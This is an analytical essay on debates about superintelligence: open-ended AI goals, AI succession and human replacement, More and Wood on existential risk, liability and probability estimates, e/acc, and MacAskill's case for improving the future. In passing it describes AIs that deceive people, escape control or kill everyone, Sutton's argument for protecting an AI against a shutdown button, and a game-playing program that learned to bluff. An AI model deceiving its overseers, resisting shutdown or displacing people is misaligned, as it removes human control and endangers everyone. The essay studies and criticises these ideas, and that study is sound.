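Goertzel has a better argument about competition. Suppose one AI can build any successor it likes, while another will build only successors that keep its identity and goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it will probably win a struggle for power. Goertzel doubts this struggle will happen, but he thinks the example undermines the claim that advanced AIs will cling to their goals. Even if he is right, people have little reason to feel safer, because the minds that are best at winning power may not treat them kindly.

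### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel's alternative comes from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which many interacting agents become increasingly coordinated without a goal fixed in advance. Their examples include evolution, growing brains, beehives and human societies. Goertzel compares this process to childhood, in which a child becomes interested in different things rather than just getting better at obtaining what a toddler wants. An AI that had to pursue its original goals forever could never develop this way.

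Goertzel expects a superintelligence to rely on its first goals early in its development and later abandon them. He would therefore build systems that cooperate and respond to feedback, rather than try to prove that an AI will keep its goals forever. He would also like people to enhance their own minds alongside these systems, so that humans feel part of whatever comes next.

If an AI can outgrow an obsession with paperclips, it can also outgrow its concern for people. Human children usually turn out decent partly because they share their parents' nature and live for years among stronger adults. Neither would be true of a superintelligence for long. Goertzel concedes that his route offers no guarantees. He also concedes that evolution, one of his main examples of an open-ended process, was cruel, wasteful and sometimes suddenly catastrophic, as when mammals replaced the dinosaurs.

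### An approved team or an open project?

Goertzel strongly objects to Bostrom's ideas about who should build superintelligence. Bostrom suggested that the scientists on a safe international project might have to live in isolation and communicate with the world through a single vetted channel, and that the project might in principle employ only one scientist. Goertzel calls this "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small, exceptionally rational elite can do the work safely.

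Goertzel thinks such a plan would waste the insight of everyone outside the group and might lead to terrible abuses. The Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye told him it was a "highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control the chosen few. Like More in his reply to Joy, Goertzel doubts that governments could enforce such a restriction when they struggle to control even nuclear weapons.

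Goertzel prefers open-source development, in which anyone can find mistakes and several AIs might keep one another in check. He accepts that a dictator or terrorist group could copy the code, but expects them to work more slowly than the wider research community. This is risky because nobody can take back published code, and a careless group could do as much damage as a malicious one. He also accepts some central control. In 2012 he proposed an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would temporarily police dangerous technologies during a gradual transition to superintelligence. He admits that this would be a kind of police state, but hopes it would be a compassionate one.

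### Merging, succession and replacement

Goertzel separates what people want for themselves and for humanity from what he calls Cosmist goals. A Cosmist cares more about life, joy and growth throughout the universe than about the particulars of present-day humans, and could therefore approve of a future without humans. Such a future could come about in three quite different ways.

The mildest is merging, in which people themselves become the new minds. Kurzweil expects this, and it is compatible with Fuller's view that being human does not depend on having an ape's body. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should survive. He eventually said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. John Smart, a futurist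 quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays–Chapter 3*, likewise calls the growing partnership between people and AI "a chrysalis".

Merging with AI may not keep people important for long. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a human and a program together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens with thinking in general, the few rich people who merge with AI will still be behind it, only slightly less so than everyone else. Goertzel cites a similar argument from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, that a cyborg whose machine part does all but a quadrillionth of the thinking is hard to tell apart from a machine.

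Succession means that people give way to separate minds that share or extend their values. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella calls such a mind a "worthy successor". According to a press report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he means an intelligence so capable and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He presented the idea to AI researchers and philosophers at a symposium in a San Francisco mansion. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that at another such gathering, the former congressman Brad Carson protested that AI could remain just a tool. In Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a transhumanist reviewing a January 2026 debate between More, Yudkowsky and other veteran Extropians calls AIs "our mind children" and wants people to meet them halfway. Judging by the title of his interview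 with Faggella, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a broader successor in mind.

The third position, replacement, is that AI may acceptably displace people whatever it values. The clearest example is the British philosopher Nick Land, whose ideas date from the 1990s. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile summary of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, describes Land as welcoming capitalism as a force that will create superintelligence and make humans extinct. Sutton is harder to place. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", but More and Bostrom could agree with that remark and still oppose wiping out humanity. His argument about the button comes closer to replacement, because it would protect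 an AI even when the AI did the wrong thing.

Elon Musk's position is also ambiguous. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres quotes Musk's post of 5 October 2026, which described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Many readers concluded that Musk wanted machines to replace people. But according to AiF's *Тайное общество. Маск рассказал о сторонниках исчезновения человечества*, he has also rejected the idea that the world would be better without humans, though he was not discussing AI.

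Torres, who regards the whole movement as a threat to humanity, thinks the distinctions matter less than transhumanists suppose. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that posthumans who began as people would also let ordinary humans die out, because humans would be useless to them and use up resources. This is a real danger for anyone who declines to merge, but it is not inevitable. People today often spend a great deal on those who can do nothing for them in return, and posthumans might do the same, depending on their values.

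### Would the successors have anything worth valuing?

Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sets out the case for replacement. Insects depend almost entirely on their genes, humans can also learn, and machines could redesign both their minds and their bodies. Nothing in physics requires humans to remain the most capable beings. Shapiro finds this argument compelling but no longer accepts its conclusion. It shows that machines might surpass people, but not that replacing people would be an improvement, just as rats can displace rare birds from an island without making it a better place.

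Artificial successors might not be conscious. If they are not, they could prove theorems and settle planets for a billion years without anyone enjoying it. Astral Codex Ten therefore asks whether AIs would be conscious, exist as individuals and care about things like art and philosophy. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, and people's impressions may be a poor substitute. The Mindplex reviewer is encouraged by Kurzweil's prediction that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not science has proved it. If Kurzweil is right, people could hand the world to machines that feel nothing, confident that they were doing the right thing.

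Some people may also accept replacement because they find the idea comforting. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that ideologies which present replacement as heroic or inevitable relieve the pain. That would help explain why such ideas spread, but it does not show that they are false.

### What succession would owe to people now alive

Even a wonderful successor would have no right to kill anyone, just as a daughter has no right to kill her parents, though they may hope her life will be better than theirs. On a person-affecting view, the successors' happiness does not compensate for the deaths of eight billion people, because the successors exist only if somebody builds them. On an impersonal view, enough happy successors could outweigh those deaths, so anyone who holds that view and still objects to the killing has to appeal to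 something else, such as people's rights.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the statistician Olle Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Majority consent would at least stop a few company executives from deciding alone, but it would not fully answer the objection, since a majority can't normally consent to the death of a minority.

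The three positions give these verdicts:

| Outcome | Merging | Succession | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People gradually become artificial minds and keep what they value | Success | Success | Acceptable |
| People have fewer children and die of old age, and AIs that share their values carry on | Loss | Success | Acceptable |
| AIs that love art and science kill everyone | Catastrophe | Disputed | Acceptable |
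| AIs kill everyone to make paperclips | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Acceptable |

Supporters of succession disagree about the third outcome because they differ on which values the successors must share. If those values include not killing people, AIs that killed everyone would not have shared them.

### Why a transhumanist might still want precaution

People who hope to merge with AI have good reason to fear an AI that kills everyone before merging becomes possible. Others hope that AI will be a worthy successor to humanity, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect this by default.

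Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and that in one in five of those cases it goes on to build a civilisation as good as the one humans would have had. Someone who does not count those cases as a loss would put the chance of catastrophe at 8 percent, which is still far too high to ignore. To put it at zero, they would have to accept replacement whatever the successors valued.

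Sunstein's case for keeping options open applies here too, because people could still hand control to better successors later but could not take it back from bad ones. This helps explain how Yudkowsky can want a ban on superintelligence even though, according to Torres, his ideal future belongs to digital minds living in vast computer simulations.

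## 2023: Existential opportunity against existential risk

The dispute reached the general public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) credits ChatGPT's good behaviour for this attention. Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay was easy to provoke into doing terrible things, and Nielsen thinks newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had been like Tay. On this account, alignment work helped start the boom that alarmed people who worry about alignment. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter, including Musk and Bengio, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many researchers in signing a one-sentence statement ranking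 the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

### More's essay

Max More responded with the essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood (2023) quoted and criticised it in *The rise of AI* on 23 June, and More explained his position in a comment three days later. Wood's quotations and More's comment preserve the argument well, though neither gives More's full list of obstacles to disaster.

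More used "existential opportunity" to mean the very large gains, such as an end to ageing, that he thought people preoccupied with extinction were overlooking. This argument continues the one about "serial extinction" that he made against Joy in 2000. He repeated it in a debate in January 2026, where, according to Mindplex, he stressed the risks of not using AGI. Some people concerned with AI safety accept part of the complaint. Rudolf and Florence write in *Positive visions for AI* that hopes for AI have shrunk as the technology has come closer, partly because people who expect extinction concentrate on avoiding it.

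More also argued that the doom scenario needs a lot to go wrong at once. He quoted eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, whose *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* explains most of them as follows:

| Condition | What prevents disaster if the condition fails |
|---|---|
| The AI has real intelligence | It cannot solve the problems in its way |
| It is agentic | It has no goals of its own and only reacts to requests |
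| It can act in the world | Its plans fail because it misunderstands physics or causes and effects |
| It is uncontrollable | People can restrain it |
| It is unique | Competing AIs keep it in check |
| It has an alien morality | It acts in ways that people would consider fair |
| It improves itself | Its power stays limited, like that of a human villain |
| It is deceptive | People see what it intends and switch it off |

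Krishnan's ninth condition was speed, because slow development would give people time to test and correct the AI. He modelled his list on the astrophysicist Frank Drake's 1961 equation, which multiplies a series of factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. When he began writing, Krishnan thought that AI safety concerns "seem silly". Listing the factors made him much more sympathetic to those concerns, although his final estimate of the risk was still lower than most.

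### Liability instead of a Department of AI

More still wanted courts to hold the creators and users of AI responsible under existing liability law, including product recalls, and under property and contract law, clarified where necessary. Insurance and other compensation schemes would cover accidents. He opposed a central "Department of AI", which he thought was the first thing most people had in mind when they called for regulation.

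*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates the attraction of liability with a railway whose steam engines throw sparks onto a farmer's crops. If the fires cause $10,000 of damage a year and the railway has to pay for it, the railway will install equipment to catch the sparks if that costs $4,000 a year. If the equipment costs $30,000 a year, the railway will compensate the farmer and keep running. Neither outcome requires an official to know the right answer in advance or to ban trains.

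According to the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, the common law of torts, which covers wrongful injuries, will largely govern the most advanced AI until legislators do more. But an article in Noema points out that a victim who sues for negligence has to show a lack of reasonable care, which courts interpret narrowly. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. An AI company that followed ordinary good practice might therefore escape liability even if the reasonable course was not to build the system. Even the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, now promotes liability. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) is model legislation to hold AI companies accountable under state product liability laws, because courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as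 a product.

Even perfect liability law works badly when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a launch with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would lose money by spending $1 billion to remove the danger, although this would spare everyone else about $100 billion in expected damage. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, since an insurer would charge for the risk or demand precautions, but only up to the amount the insurer could pay. More's preferred tools are therefore much better suited to ordinary accidents than to the largest ones, even when many people survive and can sue.

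### Is there a third path?

Wood, who shares More's hopes for advanced AI, thought the essay offered a choice between stopping AI out of fear and rushing to get its benefits. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can study the ground, find a better crossing or build a bridge instead of turning back or jumping in. He called this approach responsible development and thought it was the most likely way to reach the benefits.

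More objected that he had never proposed to rush. His essay ended with measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing, and he pointed out that someone with the views Wood described would have asked to exempt AI companies from liability. He was right about this. His Proactionary Principle allows precautions, and he found nothing to oppose in the four tasks Wood recommended, which were to investigate how AI failures could become ruinous, learn where past regulation had worked or failed, concentrate on dangers without precedent, and work out how to improve the chances of a safe transition. All four are research, however, and the two men still disagreed about who should have the power to stop a company that ignored the findings.

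### Multiplying and adding probabilities

If disaster requires all eight of Krishnan's conditions, its probability is the chance that they all hold. When the conditions are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others, one simply multiplies:

- at 70 percent each, 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058, or about 6 percent;
- at 90 percent each, 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430, or about 43 percent.

So someone can think each condition is likely and still expect no disaster. The result also depends heavily on the estimates, since raising each one from 70 to 90 percent makes disaster more than seven times as likely.

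Wood replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in many different ways. Developers might configure it badly or overlook a design flaw, criminals might hack it, it might meet conditions its makers had not anticipated, or several AIs might interact in ways nobody foresaw. Each extra route raises the total. If four independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

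1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185, or about 19 percent.

Adding the probabilities gives 20 percent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two routes both lead to catastrophe. The error is small here but grows with the probabilities. Four routes at 30 percent each would add up to an impossible 120 percent.

Multiplying probabilities is right when every condition is necessary, while Wood's method is right when any one route is enough. A full estimate uses both, multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each route and then combining the routes. For example, if More's scenario has a probability of 6 percent and four other routes have 5 percent each, the total is 1 − 0.94 × 0.95⁴, or about 23 percent. The overall danger could therefore be serious, as Wood argues, even if More is right that his scenario is improbable.

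#### Why the factors must be conditional

The conditions on Krishnan's list are unlikely to be independent, so each factor has to be the probability of that condition given that all the earlier ones hold. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of improving itself, and the chance that people cannot control it is 90 percent if it does and 10 percent if it does not. The overall chance of losing control is then 50 percent. Multiplying the two overall figures gives a 25 percent chance that the AI both improves itself and escapes control, but the correct figure is 50 percent of 90 percent, or 45 percent.

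If one underlying cause, such as a large jump in ability, made all eight conditions hold or fail together, a 70 percent chance of each would mean a 70 percent chance of disaster instead of 6 percent. The same kind of dependence would lower Wood's figure. If his four routes always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because all four depended on the same design flaw, the total would be 5 percent instead of 19.

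Krishnan assumed independence because an AI could, for instance, be deceptive without being uncontrollable. This shows only that the two can occur separately, which doesn't make them independent. He conceded that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", a lesson he took from finance, and excluded AIs so intelligent that people would be like dust beside them. Superintelligence is close to the case he excluded, so his low estimate applies less well to it than to less intelligent AIs.

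#### How each method can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can lead to what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any outcome looks improbable once someone divides it into enough steps, because people are reluctant to call a step nearly certain. Twenty steps at 90 percent each give only 12 percent. Krishnan was not very worried about this, since he expected people to adjust each estimate with the others in mind. That would solve the problem, but it is hard to do. It requires estimating how likely an AI is to deceive people if it is already intelligent, agentic, self-improving and beyond their control, which is very different from estimating how likely AI in general is to be deceptive.

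The product is also wrong if one of the conditions is unnecessary. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), Wood warns of catastrophic risks from the few people who will control systems close to human-level AI. Such a system could do the damage by obeying its owners, so it would not need an alien morality, nor would it need to deceive them or escape their control.

Wood's method has the opposite weakness, since anyone with enough imagination can keep adding routes to catastrophe. Forty independent routes at 5 percent each give a combined probability of 87 percent. Each route needs its own evidence, and most consist of several steps. For example, a hacker who took over an AI would still have to use it to kill people. Wood also undermined his arithmetic by calling his factors additive while saying that catastrophe would come from adverse developments in two or more of them together. If four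 independent factors each had a 5 percent chance of going wrong and disaster needed at least two, its probability would be about 1.4 percent, not 19 percent.

More admitted that this part of Wood's reply made him think hardest. He had been uneasy about multiplying, so after explaining the method he had listed obstacles to disaster without calculating a total. He still thought his approach mostly suited the specific scenario of AI doom, and agreed that Wood's approach made sense for the full range of risks. He suspected that they disagreed little, since they were discussing different dangers. This is only partly convincing, because a hacked or badly designed AI might also kill everyone, and a government deciding whether to allow a launch needs to know the total risk from all routes to that outcome.

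Nielsen rejects the idea of a "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He became frustrated when he heard people at AI companies use the term as if their own decisions did not affect it. A reader of Krishnan's post similarly observed that people can work on making AI controllable but cannot change the factors in the Drake equation. *varieties of doom* argues that every part of doom is entangled with every other part, so a single measure may change several factors at once. It would therefore be more useful to estimate the risk both with and without a proposed measure. Even if both estimates were badly wrong, the difference between them might still be informative.

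### Harm, ruin and the regulator

More's essay argues that precautionary regulation, by "forbidding trial and error", reduces learning and therefore its benefits. He had long made the same complaint about medicine, blaming an excessive official reaction to one patient's death in 1999 for setting gene therapy back by years. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* applied the argument to the pause letter. It argued that OpenAI was rightly learning by trial and error, and that getting everything right in one shot would take superhuman foresight.

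Wood accepted the argument where failure would cause local harm but, like Taleb and colleagues, wanted much stricter treatment where it could mean global ruin. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) gives both men some support. In his model, if regulators learn about AI's harms only by watching people use it, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse the adoption, which it could not do if a launch killed everyone.

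Wood's rule requires someone to decide beforehand whether a system threatens harm or ruin, and More doubted that a central agency would decide well. He cited the economist Gordon Tullock on the incentives of officials and on regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the agency meant to supervise them. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example of damaging regulation.

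The commission is an awkward example for his purpose. Most reactor accidents are local, so Wood could agree that the commission had been too strict and still want strict rules for superintelligence. Excessive strictness and capture are also different faults. An agency that fears blame for any accident may refuse too much, while one influenced by large companies may let them take risks and keep out their competitors. Both are good reasons to design an agency carefully, but courts have faults too, and they usually act only after somebody has been hurt.

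Much of this disagreement is about institutions, not principles. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) argues that weak versions of the two principles are compatible when applied to AI, because they require a full account of the losses from mistakes, including the mistake of blocking a useful innovation. More and Wood could both accept that argument, but they would still have to choose between a court and a regulator.

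### Andreessen: AI as a toaster

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, rejected far more of the argument for existential risk than More did. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in the same month as the exchange between Wood and More, he called developing AI a moral obligation and said the idea that it might decide to kill humanity was a "category error". He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that because it is not alive and has no goals, it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

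But Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis does not assume that AI is alive. A chess program protects its queen because that helps it win, even though it feels no fear of losing it. Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis the pessimists had. One is that AI systems will deceive people when doing so helps them succeed. Krishnan, who was not a pessimist, already had a possible example in a Meta program that learned to bluff in the board game *Diplomacy*, though he noted that people disagreed about how far it was really lying.

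Andreessen's political argument is stronger. He borrowed the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which sincere campaigners got alcohol banned in the United States and smugglers made money from the ban. He expected large AI companies to exploit public fear in a similar way to obtain rules that protected them from competitors. He thought this had happened with the banking reforms of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew larger. More's worry about capture is similar. But Andreessen also dismissed paid safety researchers as bootleggers. By that test his own firm is suspect too, since it invests in AI companies and has a large interest in weak rules, and neither side's income shows whether its arguments are sound.

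He accepted that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would misuse AI. He thought existing criminal law covered the harmful uses anyone had proposed, and that the police and armed forces should use AI for defence. He considered a Chinese victory in the AI race the greatest danger, and wanted the West to drive AI into its economy as fast and hard as it could. This approach resembles More's answer to Joy in 2000 and has the same weakness, since it does little about an accident in the defenders' own laboratory.

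Andreessen went further in October with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Fortune (2023) quotes it as calling preventable deaths caused by holding back AI "a form of murder", and asks in reply about the lives AI might end. If delaying a medicine counts as killing the patients it would have saved, carelessly launching a lethal system counts as killing too, and someone has to compare the two risks. More's principle at least calls for that comparison. The manifesto's list of enemy ideas includes "existential risk", the precautionary principle and even "risk management". Taken literally, rejecting risk management would mean rejecting the insurance More wanted. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) said Andreessen would have made a powerful case had he stopped after describing the cures and accident prevention that AI could bring.

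### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a movement on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces its public launch to a May 2022 post by Guillaume Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Two months later, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the basic ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

They start from a theory, taken from the physicist Jeremy England, that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more energy and turn more of it into entropy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this tendency, and want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding it up. They argue that competition should guide AI because no regulator can understand a system as complicated as civilisation well enough to control it. They also argue from evolutionary theory that the more a population varies in fitness,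 the faster its average fitness rises, and they conclude that rules that make everyone behave alike would slow progress.

The argument from complexity is a reasonable warning to planners, and More would accept much of it. But a natural tendency toward an outcome is not a reason to promote that outcome. One reader illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back. The argument from variation works only if failures remove some competitors and leave others, so it cannot justify experiments that might remove everyone.

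Effective accelerationists also differ from More about whom progress is for. The *Notes* profess no particular allegiance to biological life, in contrast to transhumanism. The opportunity More sees is for people now alive to escape ageing and death, whereas a universe full of intelligent machines could satisfy an effective accelerationist even if no humans lived to see it. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a transhumanist veteran of the Extropians' email list nevertheless welcomed the movement. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* argues that the movement is also close to its opponents among effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction. On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, it places the two camps about an inch apart, because they have nearly the same vision of the future, and researchers who study AI's present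 harms about three feet away from both.

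## 2025: Does work on survival neglect how good the future is?

More and Fuller accused people who study existential risk of overlooking what advanced technology could achieve. The standard reply is that the definition of existential risk already includes missed opportunities. Two of the four classes of existential risk that Bostrom listed in 2013, permanent stagnation and flawed realization, cover futures in which people survive but never get most of the benefits. Someone who cares only about existential risk therefore has a reason to prevent such futures.

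But people can include a danger in a definition and still do little about it. According to Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, people who want to help future generations tend in practice to concentrate on survival. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose series of essays was published by Forethought, a research organisation, in 2025, thinks this is a mistake. The definition also covers only "drastic" losses, so it matters how much of a good future humanity can lose before the loss counts as drastic.

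### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already found a problem with Bostrom's wording. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. This seems to be an existential catastrophe. But if people eventually escape, the loss was not permanent, so by Bostrom's definition it was not an existential catastrophe.

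They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about. Suppose the free world had an expected value of 100, life under the regime has a value of 0, and the chance of escape is 5 percent. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 5, which is a catastrophe. If the regime later makes escape impossible, the fall from 5 to 0 is another. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a rise an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one an existential hope. They think the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe.

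They admit that the lesson is not entirely new. Bostrom compares the future with the best that humanity could reach, so missing a eucatastrophe is already a catastrophe in his terms. They still want a separate word because people think more easily about events than about things that fail to happen. There is no day on which the disaster occurs when life never begins on a planet or when nobody invents a cure for ageing.

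Existential hope sounds like More's existential opportunity, but it is broader because it includes any large improvement in humanity's prospects, even an escape from danger. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of pursuing it is trying to prepare the world for whatever obstacles may come. More could fairly reply that such preparation is still mostly about obstacles.

### MacAskill's sum

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes Surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from Flourishing, which means improving the future that follows if humanity avoids them. To compare the two, he supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century and that a future with survival would be worth 10 percent of the best feasible one. He says these figures are close to his own views. Multiplying them gives the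 expected value of the future:

| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| The future becomes the best feasible | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value of the future from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

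The ratio is very sensitive to the estimates. If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the value of the future given survival, the ratio equals *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)]. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the essays, gives a range from 1.9, when *S* is 65 percent and *F* is 50 percent, to 9,801, when *S* is 99 percent and *F* is 1 percent. The size of the ratio also depends on comparing complete solutions to both problems. With MacAskill's original figures, completely solving Flourishing is worth 36 times as much as completely solving Surviving, but one percentage point of Flourishing is worth only 8 times as much as one percentage point of Surviving.

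The low value for *F* needs the most defence. MacAskill argues that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what is possible. His example is a "common-sense utopia", a society free of today's worst faults and rich in the things people now want. He suggests that moving from the present world to this utopia may be a very small gain compared with moving from there to the best feasible future. On that view, the end of ageing that More hopes for would add very little by comparison. Both men complain that people neglect good outcomes, but they have very different outcomes in mind.

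Many people would put a common-sense utopia near the top of the scale. If they are right, and the future after survival is worth 90 percent of the best feasible, making survival certain gains 0.18 while perfecting the future gains only 0.08, so survival is the larger problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, concedes that common sense favours this view, since hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. The paper's main objection is that even if there is a limit to how good a future can be, there does not seem to be a similar limit to how bad it can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If goodness is limited but futures can be almost indefinitely bad, a tiny chance of an enormous hell would make human survival undesirable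 on balance, which few people who find the common-sense view attractive would accept.

The sum also leaves out who benefits. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, while the gains from Flourishing would go mostly to people who do not exist yet. On a strictly person-affecting view, most of the 0.72 does not count. MacAskill acknowledges that special obligations to people living today generally favour work on survival.

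### Can anyone make the future better?

A donor needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve, because nobody can buy a complete solution to either problem. If it reduced the risk of not surviving from 20 to 19.8 percent, it would gain 0.0002 of the best feasible value, using MacAskill's figures. To do equally well, a million dollars spent on Flourishing would have to raise the value of the future from 10 to 10.025 percent. It is hard to tell whether any project would achieve even this small increase. For example, nobody can test how a treaty on the ownership of distant planets will turn out over a million years the way an engineer can test whether an ultraviolet lamp kills a virus.

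MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority. Forethought gives several reasons for doubt. A single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules on AI rights or space settlement usually need many governments to agree. People may also resist a rule that benefits future generations at their own expense. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has become very capable, when AI systems could do most of the work and earlier efforts may be irrelevant.

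Forethought argues that a field very few people have worked in is unlikely to be hopeless, because nobody has yet looked for the easier improvements. It guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. But neglect is ambiguous evidence about which to work on. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Forethought expects part of this demand to turn into real spending as people recognise the danger, which would leave Flourishing further behind. It also admits that the same demand may make survival work easier to expand. Advocates of survival work only have to persuade people that a danger is real, whereas advocates of Flourishing have to persuade them to care about something new.

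Multiplying *S* by *F* also hides a connection between them. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

| | Risk of catastrophe | Value if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run | 38% | 1% |

The averages are still 20 percent and 10 percent. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save has an expected value of only 1.9 percent. Preventing catastrophes is then about a fifth as valuable as it seemed. Forethought describes an opposing consideration, that the conditions which make AI more dangerous might also make the best futures better, but finds it weaker.

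The example also suggests that the choice between the two aims is partly artificial, since running the world better would improve both figures. The same problem came up in March 2025, when an online forum for effective altruists held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) on whether it was better to reduce the chance of extinction or to increase the value of futures with survival. One participant in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* replied that much of people's work affects both. They counted nearly all work on AI risk as improving the future rather than preventing extinction, because an AI that killed every human could still carry on as intelligent life from Earth. MacAskill, however, counts an AI takeover as a failure to survive. How neglected Flourishing looks therefore depends heavily on whether one counts alignment research as part of it.

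### Is an acceptable outcome enough?

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5 percent.

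The paper divides the effect of any action into two parts:

(*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ)*K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ)

*P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* is the value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript *x* stands for taking the action and *b* for the baseline of not taking it. If *K*ᵦ is 1, the first part is 0.01 for the world government and the second is −0.05, so the total is −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would consider only the first part and choose the government. But if the risk of extinction were 10 percent, the same government would be worth having.

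Bostrom anticipated part of this criticism. The paper quotes him as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful when many outcomes in between are about equally plausible. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. The paper argues in response that an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments. Groups with different values might also settle different star systems and hold them indefinitely, because it would be very difficult to attack across such distances. The value of the future could then fall almost anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much territory each group held.

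Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, raised good objections. One replied that if very many groups divided up space, the average would be hard to influence, and surviving until the division would again matter most. Another pointed out that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample does not refute it, and critics need to show that another rule would work better in practice. The same reader suspected that most bad arrangements that could become permanent would leave humanity with less than a tenth of what it could have had, and would therefore already count as existential catastrophes.

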